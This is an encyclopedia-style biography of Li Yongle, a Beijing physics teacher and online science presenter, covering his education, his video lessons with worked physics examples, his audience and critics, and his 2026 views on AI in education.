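# Li Yongle: physics teacher and Chinese online science-education host

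## His education, his teaching and his first recordings

Li Yongle (李永乐) teaches physics at the High School Affiliated to Renmin University of China (the Affiliated High School), in Beijing, and is one of China's best-known presenters of science on video. In his video lessons, which usually last a few minutes, he stands beside a board and answers a single question. By September 2020, when he was 37, he had more than 11 million followers on the Chinese video app Xigua Video, according to *Equating science with fun*, a profile in the state-owned newspaper China Daily (Wang, 2020).

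Li attracted much of this following through his choice of questions. He takes something people are already talking about and treats it as a problem in physics or mathematics. Xinmin Weekly (2021), a Shanghai news magazine, gave several examples. While the science-fiction film *The Wandering Earth* was in cinemas, Li explained the Roche limit, the distance within which a planet's gravity can pull a smaller body apart. In another lesson he asked whether a bullet fired at the sky could come down on the shooter. He has also covered mortgage rates, COVID-19 and the search for aliens. Viewers nicknamed him "Yongle Dadian", after the encyclopedia that the Ming dynasty's Yongle emperor commissioned in the fifteenth century.

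Such questions appeal to people who left school long ago. Xinmin Weekly listed Li among the teachers and professors who had attracted an online audience of working adults, and cited a survey of 1,966 young employees in which 94.5% said they had kept up the habit of studying. *Learning science in Chinese with 李永乐老师*, a Hacking Chinese guide for foreigners learning Mandarin, gives tips for following his fast speech and quick handwriting.

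At least two other people named Li Yongle work in neighbouring fields. One is a physics professor at Shanghai University. The CV on his university page, *李永乐*, lists applied chemistry at Tianjin University and a doctorate in theoretical chemistry at Nanjing University, which he was still completing when the schoolteacher took up his post in Beijing. The other writes mathematics guides for China's postgraduate entrance examination, which the schoolteacher once sat.

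### The physics competition and two universities

Most Chinese students enter university through the gaokao, the national entrance examination held each June. Recommended admission (*baosong*) lets a university offer a student a place based on competition results, without the gaokao. When Li was at school, high placings in the national competitions in mathematics, physics and a few other subjects could qualify a student for this route. The Ministry of Education has since restricted it sharply, and for the science competitions it now covers few students outside the national training squads.

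The physics competition has three rounds. The preliminary round eliminates many of the large number of entrants, the semi-final selects the strongest students in each province, and the provincial teams compete in the final. A student who fails the preliminary round cannot try again that year.

In June 2026, to encourage students about to sit the gaokao, Li told the story of how he was late for the preliminary round of a competition. The Chinese technology news site 快科技 reported it in *赶考打架迟到半小时 网红李永乐依旧凭竞赛保送北大* (2026). By Li's account, his brake cable snapped as he cycled to the exam, and he stopped at a repair stall. The repairman cut off the rest of the cable with pliers, explaining that a loose end might catch in the wheel. Li could not accept this as a repair and fought him on the spot. He arrived half an hour late, with a year of preparation at risk, but calmed down and finished the paper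 early. After the semi-final and the final, he secured a recommended place in the physics department of Peking University.

The report gives no year, score or prize for any of the three rounds. Li's age in 2020 suggests that he left school around 2001, so he was describing a morning about a quarter of a century earlier. Wang also lists a bachelor's in physics from Peking University, which gives Li's degree some further support. But Wang cites no university record, and a newspaper profile of this kind usually takes such details from its subject.

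After Peking University, Li switched subjects and applied for a master's in electronic engineering at Tsinghua University, also in Beijing. He had entered Peking University by recommendation, without sitting the gaokao, but this time he had to sit the national postgraduate entrance examination. Engineering candidates take papers in politics, a foreign language, mathematics and their chosen field. The first two carry 100 marks each and the other two 150 each, for a total of 500.

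This examination also began badly. 快科技 reported that Li ate something that upset his stomach the night before and hardly slept. He drank soy milk before the first paper, politics, spent much of it wanting to leave the room, and handed it in early. He then slept, recovered and sat the remaining papers, scoring over 140 in both mathematics and the specialist paper.

Each paper is marked out of 150, so he scored above 93% on each and more than 280 out of 300 on the two together. These two papers make up three-fifths of the total, so marks that high could offset many lost marks in politics. But universities also set a minimum for each paper, and Li must have met the one for politics. The report does not give his marks in politics or the foreign language, so his total is unknown.

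Both stories describe an accident followed by a recovery, and Li drew the same lesson from each, that real ability carries a person through bad luck. He chose and told them for nervous eighteen-year-olds, so details such as the exact length of the delay or how early he finished call for some caution. The outcomes are less doubtful. Wang had already listed the Tsinghua master's six years earlier, in an article that wasn't making this point.

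### The Affiliated High School

Li joined the Affiliated High School as a physics teacher in 2009. Wang calls it one of the best high schools in the capital, a common judgement in China, but cites no rankings or examination results. The school is in Haidian, the same district as Peking University and Tsinghua, so Li stayed in the same part of the city. Wang does not explain why Li, with a new engineering degree from Tsinghua, chose to teach rather than work in a laboratory or a company.

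The 2009 date comes from Wang's profile. A shorter article, China Daily's *Science teacher wins fame, acclaim with online videos* (2020), appeared one day earlier and mentions eleven years of teaching, which gives the same starting year. But the two articles share most of their wording, so they amount to a single piece of reporting. His teaching post is not in doubt, since the shorter article includes photographs of him taking a physics class at the school, and 快科技 still described him as a teacher there in June 2026.

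Li remembers his first few years of teaching as tiring and stressful. He stayed up until midnight preparing lesson plans, notes and quizzes for the next day. Neither of his degrees was in education, and he had no old lessons to reuse, so he had to prepare each class from scratch.

Li told Wang that he began recording his lessons because a recording posted online lasts for a long time, unlike writing on a chalkboard, which can be wiped away. An explanation that took an evening to prepare would normally reach one class, once. On video, students who had been absent could watch it, students who got lost could go back to the step they had not followed, and the teacher would not have to prepare it again from scratch.

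Li's second reason, he told Wang, was that online lessons offer cheap access to knowledge for students who cannot get to a classroom and for parents who want to help their children study. He called the internet a chance to achieve equal education for all. He had just signed an exclusive contract with Xigua Video, under which he planned to record basic high-school courses and post them free. His wish to reach people outside his own school may have grown along with his audience. The remark about the chalkboard fits much better with the situation of a young teacher with a few classes and too little sleep.

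### Toilet Classroom

In 2015 Li opened a public account called Toilet Classroom on the messaging app WeChat. A public account lets an author publish to subscribers inside the app, so Li's students could get physics lessons in the same place they read messages from friends and family, without visiting a new website or signing up for a course.

According to China Daily's *Equating science with fun*, Li explained a topic in physics or mathematics in each clip of five to ten minutes. He recorded most of the clips in his own classroom after school and posted them to the account, where students could watch them whenever they had a few minutes free.

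Li hoped that students would study in the spare minutes between other activities, and the project's name is a joke about one such moment. This is also why the clips were short. A full school lesson takes most of an hour, while a clip of five to ten minutes fits into a break, provided that it covers one idea and depends little on the previous clip. Li filmed after school, outside his teaching hours, which mattered later when some parents questioned whether he was fully committed to his job.

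China Daily reports that The Diplomat, a US current-affairs magazine, described Li's vision for Toilet Classroom as creating a Chinese Khan Academy. The newspaper gives no author, title or date for that article, and doesn't include the reasoning behind the comparison.

Khan Academy is a non-profit American website that offers free lessons. Its founder, Salman Khan, was a financial analyst who began posting short video lessons on YouTube around 2006. He started with mathematics and other topics he knew well, and later taught topics he first had to learn himself, such as entropy (*Financial analyst’s YouTube lectures on science and other topics prove popular*, Physics Today, 2010). By then, hundreds of thousands of people had watched his lessons.

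Li's project closely resembles this early stage. In both, one man explained school subjects in short, free videos and posted them on a service his viewers already used. Li, too, later moved well beyond the subjects he trained in. He told Wang that he is not a know-it-all and that he reorganises what he finds in books and online into a form people can relate to.

By 2015, though, Khan Academy offered much more than videos. Gong explains in *Khan Academy* that ordinary schooling fixes the time students spend on a topic and lets their results vary from A to F. Khan wanted every student to master the material, however long it took. Videos alone cannot show whether a student has understood, so Khan Academy added practice exercises, feedback, and tools that let teachers judge each student's level. China Daily mentions nothing of this kind in Toilet Classroom. Students could take as long as they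 needed by replaying Li's clips, but Li would learn whether the lesson had worked only when they were next in his class.

The idea was not new in China either. In 2013, Li Xuhui, a former employee of the video site Youku-Tudou, started Kuxuexi, a company modelled on Khan Academy (TechNode, 2014). It offered free video courses in six school subjects, including mathematics and physics, and tried to hold students' interest with material from daily life. Li Xuhui also wanted parents to follow the courses with their children so they could avoid paying for private tutors, which is close to what Li Yongle would tell Wang in 2020. Toilet Classroom was smaller, with two subjects and one teacher, who spent his days teaching the kind of student he was recording for.

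The China Daily profile does not say how many students subscribed to the account or how often they watched. The audience was probably modest. Wang counts Li's popular videos only from 2017, apparently treating the earlier clips as a separate, more local activity. Wang also dates Li's fame to that year, when Li's students filmed him explaining leap years and put the video online.

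## How his video lessons explain science

### The leap-year video

The leap-year video that Li's students posted in 2017 drew tens of millions of views in one day, according to Wang. The exact scale is uncertain because Wang does not name the site where it spread, and China Daily's *Best and brightest* (2020) repeats the claim in almost the same words. The response to the video made Li realise how much the general public needed science education. One of his later hits had about 2.6 million views on Xigua Video when Wang wrote in 2020.

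Leap years had no obvious link to the news in 2017, which was not a leap year. Chinese schoolchildren learn the leap-year rule as a short rhyme: one every four years, none at the century, one again every four hundred years. Many adults can recite it without knowing why the exceptions exist, which probably explains part of the video's appeal.

Li covered how to recognise a leap year and how to calculate one. The calculation below is a reconstruction, and its figures are not quoted from him. It starts from the length of the solar year, which is about 365.2422 days according to *Doing the Math on Why We Have Leap Day*, an article for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) (Tavernier, 2024). A calendar year must have a whole number of days, so some years must be longer than others for the average to match the solar year.

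Adding one day every four years gives an average of 365.25 days. Julius Caesar's calendar worked this way, and it runs slightly long. Tavernier puts the excess at about 45 minutes in each four-year cycle, or roughly three days in 400 years. By 1582 the spring equinox had drifted ten days from its date in the fourth century, and Pope Gregory XIII introduced the present rule to stop the drift. Years divisible by 100 lose their leap day, unless they are also divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, and 2100 will not be. Over 400 years this leaves 97 leap days instead of 100, and the average year becomes:

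365 + 1/4 − 1/100 + 1/400 = 365.2425 days

Each term in the sum brings the calendar closer to the solar year:

| Rule | Average year (days) | Error per year | Time to drift by one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leap years | 365 | 5 h 49 min short | about 4 years |
| One year in four | 365.25 | 11 min long | about 128 years |
| One in four, but no century years | 365.24 | 3 min short | about 450 years |
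| Present rule | 365.2425 | 26 s long | more than 3,000 years |

The third row explains the last part of the rhyme. Dropping every century leap year would overcorrect, so the rule restores one in four. Viewers need to know only fractions to follow this, and they learn the reason for a rule they were taught in primary school.

### How a lesson runs

Li's videos usually begin with a story from daily life or something in the news. He then names the principle behind it, works through a derivation or a drawing on the board, and answers the opening question. Li told Wang that people are interested in topics related to their daily life, so he has to connect life and science.

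In August 2020, Olle Linge, the language teacher who runs Hacking Chinese, wrote in *李永乐老师 (Chinese Science teacher on YouTube)* (2020) that each lesson keeps to one specific topic and has a clear, logical structure. Some videos answer a curious question, while others teach basic science. Linge was about halfway through Li's almost 400 videos when he wrote a longer guide, which appears in Hacking Chinese's *Articles published in March 2021* (2021). He admired how Li starts from basic principles and builds up only what the question requires. Linge teaches Chinese, not physics, so his praise is better evidence of clarity than of scientific accuracy.

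The videos are plainly produced, with Li standing in front of a board and facing a camera on a tripod. He used a blackboard at least in 2020 and 2021. Wang describes him using a chalkboard, China Daily published a photograph of him in front of a blackboard, and Hacking Chinese mentions his writing on the blackboard.

Linge found Li's pronunciation clear but estimated that he speaks at least 50% too fast for a lesson, and advised learners to play the videos at three-quarters speed. By that estimate, even the slowed version would be over 10% too fast. Li's handwriting is also hard to read without long practice reading handwritten Chinese. Subtitles in simplified characters make up for both problems, because viewers can pause and read them. On YouTube, most videos also have transcripts in simplified and traditional characters, and some have an English version, which Linge took to be machine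 translation.

Linge, who listened to the lessons over hundreds of kilometres of walking and running, also found that someone with near-native Chinese can follow most of them from the sound alone. So although the board is always in the picture, Li explains most of the reasoning aloud and uses the drawings and figures to support it.

In one of the videos Linge recommends, Li used a job-interview question about rats and poison to teach binary numbers. In a simple version, one of eight bottles contains poison, and a rat that drinks from it dies by the next day. The task is to find the bottle in one round with as few rats as possible. Three rats are enough if the bottles are numbered from 0 to 7 in binary, as 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111. The first rat drinks from every bottle whose first digit is 1, and the second and third rats do the same for the second and third digits. If the first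 and third rats die and the second survives, the poison is in bottle 101, number 5. Each extra rat doubles the number of bottles that can be tested, so ten rats can test 1,024. Li then turned to the eight trigrams of the *Book of Changes*, the ancient Chinese divination text. A trigram has three lines, each broken or unbroken, which also gives eight combinations.

Li also uses films to introduce scientific ideas. When *The Wandering Earth* was in cinemas, he explained the Roche limit, which matters to the plot because the Earth passes dangerously close to Jupiter. For a body that deforms like a fluid, the limit is about 2.44 times the planet's radius, multiplied by the cube root of the planet's density divided by the body's density. For the Earth near Jupiter, the limit is a little over 100,000 kilometres from Jupiter's centre. Xinmin Weekly reported that during the run of the third *Avengers*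 film, Li discussed why the villain Thanos wants to wipe out half the people in the universe. The question involves population growth. A population that doubles at a steady rate recovers from such a loss in one doubling time, and halving the Earth's population in 2018 would have returned it only to its level in the early 1970s.

### Tianwen-1 and the route to Mars

On 23 July 2020 China launched Tianwen-1, its first independent mission to Mars. Li posted a video explaining how engineers had chosen the date, what a Hohmann transfer orbit is, and why it is the preferred route from Earth to Mars. Wang reports these three points but not Li's figures.

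The date looks odd at first. Mars was about 100 million kilometres away in late July and getting closer. According to *数说“探火”*, in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (2020), it would be only 62 million kilometres away around 14 October. Waiting until then would seem to shorten the journey.

A spacecraft follows a curved path to Mars. It leaves with the Earth's motion around the Sun, gets a push from its rocket, and then coasts. Tao Jianzhong, a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Spaceflight Technology, told Xinmin Weekly that a spacecraft's speed determines its orbit. He explained that Tianwen-1 was in effect circling the Sun on its way to Mars. The engineers had picked the path that used the least fuel, which was not the shortest one.

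The Hohmann transfer orbit is the standard example of such a path. As The Planetary Society's *Hohmann transfer orbit diagram* shows, it is an ellipse around the Sun, with its nearest point at the Earth's distance and its farthest at Mars's. The spacecraft leaves the Earth at the near point and travels half of the ellipse, reaching Mars on the opposite side of the Sun. Wenhui Daily mistakenly called this path a parabola, an open curve that would carry the spacecraft away from the Sun for good.

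This reconstruction of the calculation uses numbers from a NASA JPL high-school exercise, *Let's Go to Mars! Calculating Launch Windows*. They are not quoted from Li. Distances are in astronomical units (1 AU is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun).

1. **The size of the ellipse.** The Earth is 1 AU from the Sun, and Mars is on average 1.52 AU from it. The long axis of the ellipse is therefore 2.52 AU, and half of it, called the semi-major axis, is 1.26 AU.
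2. **The travel time.** Kepler's third law relates the time for one orbit, P, to the semi-major axis, a. With P in years and a in AU, P² = a³. For a = 1.26, P is about 1.41 years, or 517 days. The spacecraft covers only half the orbit, so the trip takes about 259 days.
3. **The position of Mars at launch.** Mars goes round the Sun in 687 days, or 0.524 degrees a day. In 259 days it moves about 136 degrees. The spacecraft arrives 180 degrees from where it started, so Mars must begin 180 − 136 = 44 degrees ahead of the Earth.

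NASA JPL compares this to a quarterback throwing the ball to where the receiver will be. If the spacecraft launched at the wrong time, it would reach Mars's orbit while Mars was somewhere else.

The July date follows from the same numbers. The Earth gains about 0.46 degrees on Mars each day, so it needs about 95 days to close a gap of 44 degrees. The best time to leave is therefore about three months before the planets line up. The Earth needs about 780 days to gain a full lap, so the chance comes only once every 26 months. The half-ellipse is roughly 590 million kilometres long, far more than the distance between the planets.

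The real flight took 202 days, 57 fewer than the ideal figure. Duan, Zhang and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Orbit Determination Accuracy in Interplanetary Transfer Section of Mars Probe* that Tianwen-1 made four mid-course corrections and one larger manoeuvre in deep space before Mars captured it on 10 February 2021. The school calculation assumes that both planets move in circles, at constant speed and in the same plane, and NASA JPL tells teachers that none of this is true. Mars's distance from the Sun varies between about 1.38 and 1.67 AU. Engineers also adjust the Hohmann path to suit the mission, which can lengthen or shorten the trip. The simple version still explains why the launch came in summer and why the journey took months.

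### The chair challenge and the complaint about rigour

As Li's audience grew, some viewers complained that his videos were not serious enough. His lesson on the chair challenge, a stunt that spread on social media in 2019, is a good test of that complaint because the physics is simple and the answer is open to dispute.

In the chair challenge, the participant stands with feet together and toes against a wall, takes two steps back, bends forward until the head touches the wall, lifts a chair to the chest and tries to stand up. Most women can do it, but most men cannot. Santora notes in *The Chair Challenge, Explained* that even the strongest men seem to fail. In his six-minute video, Li and a friend first tried it themselves. Li then drew gravity, the supporting force and the position of the body's centre of gravity on the board. According to Wang, Li's answer was that men fail because they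 have larger feet.

Foot size affects how far people stand from the wall. *Here’s why the #ChairChallenge is nearly impossible for men*, from the Cleveland television station WKYC, explains that each step goes heel to toe, so the toes end up two foot-lengths from the wall. That is 48 centimetres for someone with 24-centimetre feet and 54 centimetres for someone with 27-centimetre feet. While the head rests against the wall, the wall helps hold the body up. Once the head comes away, the person tips forward unless their centre of gravity is above their feet. Standing farther back puts the feet farther behind the centre of gravity. Strong muscles do not help much, because the problem is balance.

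Large feet cannot be the whole explanation, because the result depends on the length of the feet relative to the rest of the body. If a woman who can do the challenge were 10% larger in every direction, her feet would take her 10% farther from the wall, but her head and trunk would also be 10% longer. Her centre of gravity would still be above her feet, so she could still stand up. Men's feet are on average slightly longer than women's relative to height, so Li's explanation holds in part, but the effect is smaller than the difference in shoe sizes suggests.

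The distribution of weight matters too. The Daily Dot's *This TikTok ‘chair challenge’ works for women—but not for most men* (2019) gives women's lower centre of gravity as the main reason for the difference and mentions foot size only as a possibility. When a person bends forward, weight around the hips stays over the feet, while weight in the chest and shoulders extends towards the wall. A heavier chair shifts the balance further forward. Long shoes increase the distance from the wall, though a participant can partly compensate by bending the knees and pushing the hips back. Testing men and women of similar height at the same distance from the wall would help to separate these causes. If foot size were the only reason, the difference between them should largely disappear.

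The critics have a point, because Li's drawing shows the right mechanism but his conclusion names only one cause when there are at least two. Some of the overstatement may be Wang's, since a newspaper summary of a six-minute video can easily leave out a qualification.

In response to the complaint, Li said that science outreach aims to spread knowledge in a simplified form, which sometimes means explaining things in a relatable and "not too rigorous" way. He told Wang that online criticism had angered him at first, but that he was learning not to take it personally.

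This is a reasonable general defence. Scientists who write for schools also simplify. Tavernier describes 365.2422 days as the time the Earth takes to go once around the Sun, but strictly it is the time from one spring equinox to the next, and a full orbit measured against the stars takes about 20 minutes longer. This difference doesn't affect the leap-year rule, because the calendar is meant to follow the seasons. Treating the orbits as circles makes the Mars figures less exact but doesn't change the reason for the launch date. In the chair video, however, the simplification affects the answer, and a viewer could conclude that shoe size decides who can stand up.

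According to Hacking Chinese, Li's video about rats and poison rejected the popular idea that the *Book of Changes* inspired the German philosopher Leibniz to develop binary numbers, because Leibniz learned about the book too late for it to have influenced his work. Li rejected the idea even though it would have made a flattering ending for a Chinese audience.

*透视科普“网红”现象*, a 2023 Shaoyang News article on science celebrities, cited experts who called short science videos a kind of fast food that cannot replace systematic study. Li's format is open to this criticism even when his videos are accurate, because a lesson built around one question teaches only the physics that the question needs. The Mars video presents Kepler's third law as a tool for finding a travel time. Learning where the law comes from and using it on unfamiliar problems takes a longer course and exercises.

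## Platforms, critics and his public role in 2026

### His audience on three platforms

The clearest record of Li's growth comes from Xigua Video, owned by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In September 2020 Wang reported that Li had more than 11 million followers there and had made over 400 videos since 2017, at least nine a month, alongside his school job.

Some of this growth came as China's short-video audience expanded by 125 million between the end of 2018 and March 2020, to 773 million users. Wang also cites a People's Daily count of around 90,000 science video creators in February 2020, each with tens of thousands of followers. Li's following was therefore hundreds of times larger than was typical in his field.

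YouTube is blocked in mainland China, so most of Li's viewers on the site probably live elsewhere, which would explain why he provides transcripts in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Linge heard of the channel from a Reddit user and recommended it in August 2020 for its lessons in physics, chemistry and mathematics. There is less evidence of Li's reach on Bilibili, a video site with a young audience. Xinmin Weekly discussed him in an October 2021 article about people who study there. It reported that another teacher in the article, the Fudan University literature professor Liang Yong'an, had nearly 560,000 followers about a year after he began posting.

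Linge, Xinmin Weekly and the outlets that covered Li in June 2026 give no follower count for him, so the 2020 Xigua figure remains the only one with a date.

A year later, in November 2021, the state-run newspaper Global Times reported on an internal ByteDance letter that placed Xigua Video and the news app Toutiao under Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Ke's *ByteDance merges Toutiao and Xigua with Douyin* lists education as a separate unit in the new structure, so Li's free school lessons were on an app in the news and entertainment business. The merger did not in itself close Xigua or delete its accounts, and neither Ke nor Global Times mentions what happened to creators' contracts.

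### What a follower count measures

Follower counts include people who have stopped watching, and adding the counts from several apps can count the same person more than once. Even if nobody has two accounts on the same app, a presenter with 10 million followers on one app and 4 million on another could be followed by anywhere from 10 million to 14 million people.

A biology presenter who posts as 无穷小亮 wrote in People's Daily in August 2026 that he had more than 50 million followers in total across all platforms. Li's figure of 11 million comes from one app six years earlier, so the two figures do not establish who has the larger audience.

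Follower counts don't show how many people watch a particular video. Li's chair-challenge video, one of his best-known lessons, had about 2.6 million views on Xigua when Wang wrote. Even if every view came from a different follower, fewer than a quarter of his followers had watched it there. His leap-year video drew tens of millions of views in a day, though he was hardly known at the time.

Neither number shows whether anyone learned physics. Xinmin Weekly describes a person who never took the postgraduate entrance examination but spent over four hours watching highlights of a tutor's lectures on it. Another viewer, who had found school physics a "black hole", enjoyed a course on the universe. The magazine concludes that knowledge is plentiful but the skill of making people like it is scarce. By that standard, a large following is an achievement. To find out whether viewers also learn, a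 researcher would have to test them before a lesson, after it and again some weeks later, and compare their results with those of people who had not watched it.

### The exclusive contract and equal education

Li signed with Xigua in late July 2020. Wang's profile, published about six weeks later, reports that Li planned to record the basic high-school courses with other science presenters on the app, which would offer them free. He also planned to teach what he had learned about making popular videos, so that more people could produce them. The profile contains no timetable, number of lessons or fee.

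Li defended the project as a step towards equal education. Good teachers are scarce, and a classroom holds only a few dozen students. A recording costs almost nothing to show to one more person, so a student far from Beijing can hear the same explanation as a student at the Affiliated High School. Li noted that the pandemic had brought more government and company support for online teaching. He also thought that people who understood real science would be harder to exploit with misinformation.

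The argument is strongest on price, because free lessons help families that cannot pay for a tutor. Some of Li's topics are also directly useful outside school. One of his videos compared fixed-rate mortgages with loans tied to the loan prime rate, a benchmark for bank lending. Many Chinese borrowers had to choose between the two in 2020.

Equal access to free videos does not guarantee equal results, because students also need time, a quiet place and enough prior knowledge to follow the lesson. Students who already do well may use the videos most, which could widen the gap even as everyone benefits. Li's own students had a further advantage because they could ask questions in class when they got lost.

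An exclusive contract normally keeps a presenter's new work off competing sites, which conflicts somewhat with a promise to reach everyone. Wang does not explain how exclusivity affected Li's other channels. Li's older lessons, at least, stayed on YouTube, where Linge recommended them on 14 August 2020, a few weeks after the signing.

The video counts are weak evidence of whether Li posted all his newer lessons on YouTube. Xigua had more than 400 of his videos in September 2020, and Linge's guide of March 2021 put the YouTube total at almost 400. If Li had kept up his earlier pace and posted everything on YouTube, the total there would have been around 450. Some new lessons may have appeared only on Xigua, Li may have slowed down, or Linge may have rounded the number.

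### The parents and the Zhihu debate

Some parents of Li's students asked whether he was fully engaged in his school job. Wang does not report how many complained, what prompted them or how the school replied.

Their worry was reasonable, because even if Li filmed outside teaching hours, research, editing and public events took time that might otherwise have gone into marking or helping a student who was stuck. Wang compares the demands of Li's fame with Li's difficult first years as a teacher. Li told Wang that he could not stop, because so many people were waiting for his work.

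None of this shows that his classes suffered. Experience cuts preparation time, and explaining an idea to millions of people online may help him explain it better to a class of forty. The parents' question can't be answered without comparing his teaching load and his students' results before and after 2017 with those of colleagues who taught similar classes.

Users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, had a broader debate about the value of Li's lessons and his teaching methods. Wang mentions the debate without quoting either side. Praise for the videos would not have settled it, because a presenter can choose a topic that suits a short explanation, while a schoolteacher has to cover the whole syllabus, including the dull parts, and make sure that students can use it in an examination.

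Li defended his simplifications to viewers who wanted more rigour, but Wang records no specific answer to the parents. Li was trying not to take criticism personally, which is a sensible way to deal with abuse from strangers, though parents of current students have a stronger claim to a reply.

### His post in 2026

On 6 June 2026 快科技 described Li as a well-known science blogger and a teacher at the Affiliated High School. Later that month the interview programme Cyber Dialogue (赛博对话) called him a science writer. On the programme he talked about marking, supervising examinations and his students' questions, as a working teacher would.

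The only evidence for his current post is one news item from 快科技. It does not cite the school, and journalists sometimes repeat an old job title. Neither outlet names a book, an award or a public office. A staff list from the school would confirm whether he still teaches there and how many classes he teaches.

### AI and university applications

Li appeared on the 51st episode of Cyber Dialogue, which an account under Sina's new-media laboratory published on 23 June 2026. He and the host, Gao Fei, discussed AI in education and choosing a degree. The programme released short clips over the following days. Their captions are a sentence or two long and in the editors' words, so they are a more reliable guide to his conclusions than to his reasons.

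The timing explains the main subject, as some 12.9 million candidates had just finished the gaokao and had to list the universities and subjects they wanted. Students who aim too high may miss every choice, and those who aim too low end up on a less competitive course than their marks allowed. Advisers therefore compare a student's rank in the province with the ranks that each course accepted in earlier years.

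Li said that mature AI models for advising on university applications combine years of admissions data with the experience of veteran advisers, according to 赛博对话's *AI时代如何让高考分数花在刀刃上* (2026). He said they can consider a student's score, interests and career plans, and so reduce the advantage of families who know more about the system. This extends his 2020 argument about cheap lessons to cheap advice.

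Past admissions become a less reliable guide when many students receive the same advice. If a model recommends a course to thousands of students as a good option with a relatively low entry rank, many will apply and the required rank will rise. The advice therefore works best when few students receive it. A good system would have to predict how other applicants will react, including those using the same system.

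Li also told students to weigh their family circumstances and talents rather than chase fashionable subjects. He warned of a "dumbbell-shaped" job market in which AI replaces the middle layer. The caption does not specify the jobs, but people who use the term usually mean routine office work in the middle, with highly skilled work at one end and hands-on services at the other.

### What AI could do for teachers

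In 赛博对话's *AI对教育是好是坏？* (2026), Li judged that AI does more good than harm in education. Students can get an answer at any hour, and teachers can offload repetitive work. The first benefit fills a gap in his own videos, because students can't ask questions when they replay them.

Li said in 赛博对话's *AI精准定位知识漏洞 传统教育工具做不到* (2026) that a general-purpose AI model can find the different reasons behind wrong answers, while a traditional question bank cannot. In a hypothetical case, two students are asked what happens to a car's braking distance when its speed doubles, and both say it doubles. The correct answer is that it quadruples, because the energy the brakes must remove grows with the square of the speed. One student thinks kinetic energy is proportional to speed. The other wrote the right formula but calculated 2² as 2. A simple question bank marks both answers wrong and sets both students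 more braking problems. A model that reads their working can send the first back to kinetic energy and tell the second to check the arithmetic.

In 赛博对话's *AI能替代老师判作业吗？* (2026), Li complained about two chores, including marking. He said marking takes too long, whereas an AI tool can analyse errors from a photograph of the work. This is a real saving if the teacher still reads the analysis, but a teacher who only files it loses a main source of knowledge about the class.

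The other chore is supervising examinations, which he finds tedious. In 赛博对话's *AI监考能替代真人吗？* (2026), he imagined AI handling the routine work while a human teacher dealt with emergencies. The teacher would probably also have to review the candidates the system flagged. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest candidates, a school with 1,000 of them would have about ten false alarms in each examination.

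Li also sees a use for AI in preparing lessons. Textbooks shorten the history of science, and he said in 赛博对话's *AI能快速补充教材中被简化的知识点* (2026) that AI can quickly gather the original views from different works and help a teacher explain the logic behind them. He gave Aristotle's mechanics as an example.

The caption does not set out his account of Aristotle, but the case is easy to reconstruct. School textbooks usually report that Aristotle thought heavy objects fall faster, and that Galileo proved him wrong. Aristotle was thinking about motion through a medium such as air or water. An object falling through a fluid stops accelerating when the drag on it equals its weight. At ordinary speeds, and ignoring buoyancy, this happens at:

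v = √(2mg / ρCA)

Here m is the object's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, ρ the density of the fluid, C a number that depends on the object's shape, and A its cross-sectional area. If two balls have the same size and shape but one is four times as heavy, the heavier one ends up falling twice as fast. Aristotle was right that it falls faster, but his rule would make it four times as fast.

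Aristotle argued in the *Physics* that heavy and light bodies would fall equally fast in a void. He thought this absurd and took it as evidence that a void could not exist. A student who learns this sees that Aristotle was reasoning from a bad premise, not just making the foolish mistake described in the textbook.

This is consistent with Li's earlier defence of simplification. A teacher who knows the full argument can decide what to leave out. The teacher should still read the passages the AI cites, because a neat summary of Aristotle may itself be a simplification.

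Li suggested that history teachers discuss imagined decisions with AI while planning a lesson, according to 赛博对话's *老师善用AI工具有用吗？* (2026). A class might ask what would have happened if the Ming court had continued Zheng He's ocean voyages after 1433. The AI could argue that trade would have grown, then that the voyages would have been ruinously expensive, and students could look for evidence on each side. The exercise works only if they keep the historical record separate from the imagined events. Li teaches physics, so he was proposing this for colleagues rather than describing his own lessons.

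He did not want every teacher to work this way. In 赛博对话's *教书育人目标一致 AI时代教学方法不必强求* (2026), he said a teacher's job is to seek truth in teaching a subject, and goodness and beauty in bringing up the young. He added that styles can differ and that a teacher who takes students seriously is a good one.

### Good questions and the future of exams

Li said in a 赛博对话 clip of 28 June that, because of AI, remembering a wide range of facts is no longer a core advantage and education should turn towards creative thinking. He thinks asking good questions now matters more than remembering answers.

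In another 赛博对话 clip, Li recalled one student asking how insect-eating plants work and another asking for the probability that the Calabash Brothers would rescue their grandfather. The brothers are seven boys born from gourds who fight the demons holding him captive in a 1980s Chinese cartoon. Li said that children who ask such questions tend to think more independently.

The cartoon question shows what he means, because it has no answer until somebody decides how to model the story. Suppose each brother tries once, succeeds with probability p, and is unaffected by the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

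1 − (1 − p)⁷

With p = 0.2, this is about 79%. An AI model or a competent student can do that calculation at once. Noticing that the assumptions are poor is harder. The brothers have different powers, and the demons learn their weaknesses. A student needs to know some probability before seeing this. Good questions depend on knowledge, including some that students have to memorise. The examples also cannot show whether asking questions makes children independent or independent children ask more questions.

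Li, who got into both his universities through traditional exams, would change examinations to match. In a 赛博对话 clip of 25 June, he said future tests need not be confined to one paper and could let students use AI to solve real problems, with marks for practical ability and innovation.

The main obstacle is keeping the exam fair for so many candidates. Set questions with standard answers are narrow, but markers can apply the same scheme to everyone. If a single open task took 20 minutes to mark, marking it for all of this year's gaokao candidates would take 4.3 million hours. AI could do much of the marking, but families would need to trust its judgement of originality. Every candidate would also need the same AI tools, or the exam would partly measure what their parents could afford.
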